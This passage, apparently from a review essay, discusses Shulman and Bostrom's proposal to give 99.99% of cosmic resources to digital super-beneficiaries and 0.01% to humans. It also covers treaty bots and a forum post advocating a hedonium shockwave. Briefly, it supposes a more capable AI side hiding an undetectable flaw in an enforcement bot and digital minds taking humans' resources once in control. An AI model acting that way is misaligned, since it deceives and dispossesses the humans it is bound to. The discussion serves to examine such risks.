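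Writers on the ethics of animals and AI often propose principles that could require humans to give up far more than that. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three recent books, finds that all three contain arguments that look radical at face value. But the books play down these implications and recommend fairly conservative near-term steps.

### The 99.99% compromise

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a technologically mature civilisation. The table shows how good each policy is for each side, as a percentage of how good that side's favourite policy would be.

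| Policy | For a total utilitarian | For ordinary humans |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Very low | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

Suppose nobody knows yet which side will be in control. If the percentages measure how good each outcome is, humans should gamble on getting everything only if their chance of winning is above 90%. A total utilitarian should gamble only if the super-beneficiaries' chance is above 99.99%. If the humans' chance is between 0.01% and 90%, both sides prefer the compromise. The compromise is also a hedge for people who aren't sure which side ought to win.

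Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain the figure of 90%. They presumably think that extra wealth helps people less the more they have. We can test this by assuming that a person's well-being is zero at 100 watts, about what a human body runs on, and rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in power. Receiving 0.01% of the resources instead of all of them then always lowers well-being by four units. The table assumes ten billion people and stars like the Sun.

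| Resources to divide | Well-being with everything | Well-being with 0.01% | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 14.6 | 10.6 | 73% |
| 10^13 stars, as in the Virgo Supercluster | 27.6 | 23.6 | 86% |
| 10^22 stars | 36.6 | 32.6 | 89% |

On this assumption, 90% is only slightly too high for a civilisation that can reach a large part of the universe. It is too low if people soon have everything they could use, and much too high for someone who wants endless copies of themselves. Mathers notes that in *Astronomical Waste* Bostrom himself suggested future humans might have new ways to be happy that use a lot of resources.

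The compromise could also leave humans better off than if they kept the entire output of an economy without digital workers. Mathers and Arb stress in their summary that an economy with digital workers would produce far more. If it produced more than 10,000 times as much, 0.01% of its output would exceed everything humans could produce alone.

Bostrom and Shulman later suggested three minimum levels for humanity, and thought the case for each was weaker than for the one before. The first is that everyone should at least have access to a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. For ten billion people, that comes to 0.001% of the total, a tenth of the human share in the compromise. The third is that existing humanity should control perhaps 10% of everything, a thousand times the human share in the compromise. A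 total utilitarian would find the third level much harder to accept.

Humans would have trouble keeping their share of resources, whatever its size. Just 0.01% of the Virgo Supercluster is a billion stars, enough to run 10^34 minds. Super-beneficiaries may see giving up those stars as a small sacrifice while they could still lose everything. Once they are safely in control, a total utilitarian would consider it a waste to leave the stars to humans.

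Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happen as often as they have in the past, but at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If a society has one such upheaval per century as its minds experience time, and those minds run a thousand times faster than ours, an upheaval would occur about every five weeks, and a human who lives for 80 years would go through 800.

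They suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently, could make it last. If both sides built the bot together, the more capable side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't detect, so it would be safer for the less capable side to design the bot and the more capable side to inspect it. Humans would probably be the less capable side, so this would work only if they could design an AI capable enough to police minds far beyond their own.

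Shulman and Bostrom also suggest filling the population with happy minds who want to preserve the agreement, although designing minds to consent raises the same problems as designing worker minds. They propose testing the arrangement by asking whether we would accept it among humans. We might accept a small community keeping its ancestral land while its neighbours prosper, but we would find this much harder to accept if the neighbours were starving. The compromise therefore depends on limits to copying. If digital minds multiplied until 99.99% of the resources barely kept them alive, they would have a strong complaint against humans with a tenth of a star each.

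### Turning nearly everything into hedonium

*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can), proposes an even more lopsided division. It argues that utilitarians should aim to turn as much of the universe's unthinking matter as possible into hedonium, using self-copying probes like the ones in Pearce's scenario. The technology might be centuries or millennia away, but the author thinks so much happiness is at stake that even a slight increase in the chance of success matters more than almost anything else we could do. The author considers spreading hedonium the best thing intelligent life could achieve, and is not trying to make utilitarianism look absurd.

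To reassure people, the author suggests leaving alone every solar system that contains life. The probes could still convert far more than 99.999% of the universe, while art and culture continued in the rest. This would also be a hedge in case something besides pleasure matters.

That hedge might satisfy someone concerned only with the human standard of living, but it didn't satisfy a commenter who wanted to turn a lot of matter into art, culture and diverse conscious beings. This person was happy for hedonists to make hedonium with their own part of the universe. They were also willing to trade to make other things more blissful if they had to give up little, but not to hand over 99.9999% of everything.

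Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would face the same problem with this commenter. It works because ordinary humans need only a tiny share of resources to live very well, but someone who wants as many civilisations full of art as possible cares about the other 99.99% as much as the hedonist does. The compromise might suit this person better if the super-beneficiaries had rich lives and were not bare reward circuits.

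Another commenter objected that nobody should convert nearly everything into hedonium without being extraordinarily confident in their ethical views. This person preferred the philosopher William MacAskill's idea of a "long reflection", in which a civilisation that is safe from disaster spends perhaps many centuries working out what a good future would be. Delay wastes resources, but the commenter thought this loss was small compared with the risk of a terrible mistake.

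The arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose we would have a 60% chance of choosing the best use of the universe today and a 70% chance after a long reflection, and that a wrong choice is worth nothing. Waiting is then worthwhile if it wastes less than a seventh of the resources. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a reflection of ten thousand years would waste about a millionth of its light. The bigger danger is that someone less patient might settle the universe first.

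A third commenter thought that even people who are sure about hedonium shouldn't treat it as a separate cause. They would do better to work on human survival and spaceflight, because research on hedonium has no obvious benefit centuries before anyone can make it. The commenter who wanted art and culture could support the same work, and the two sides wouldn't have to settle their disagreement until the probes were ready to leave.
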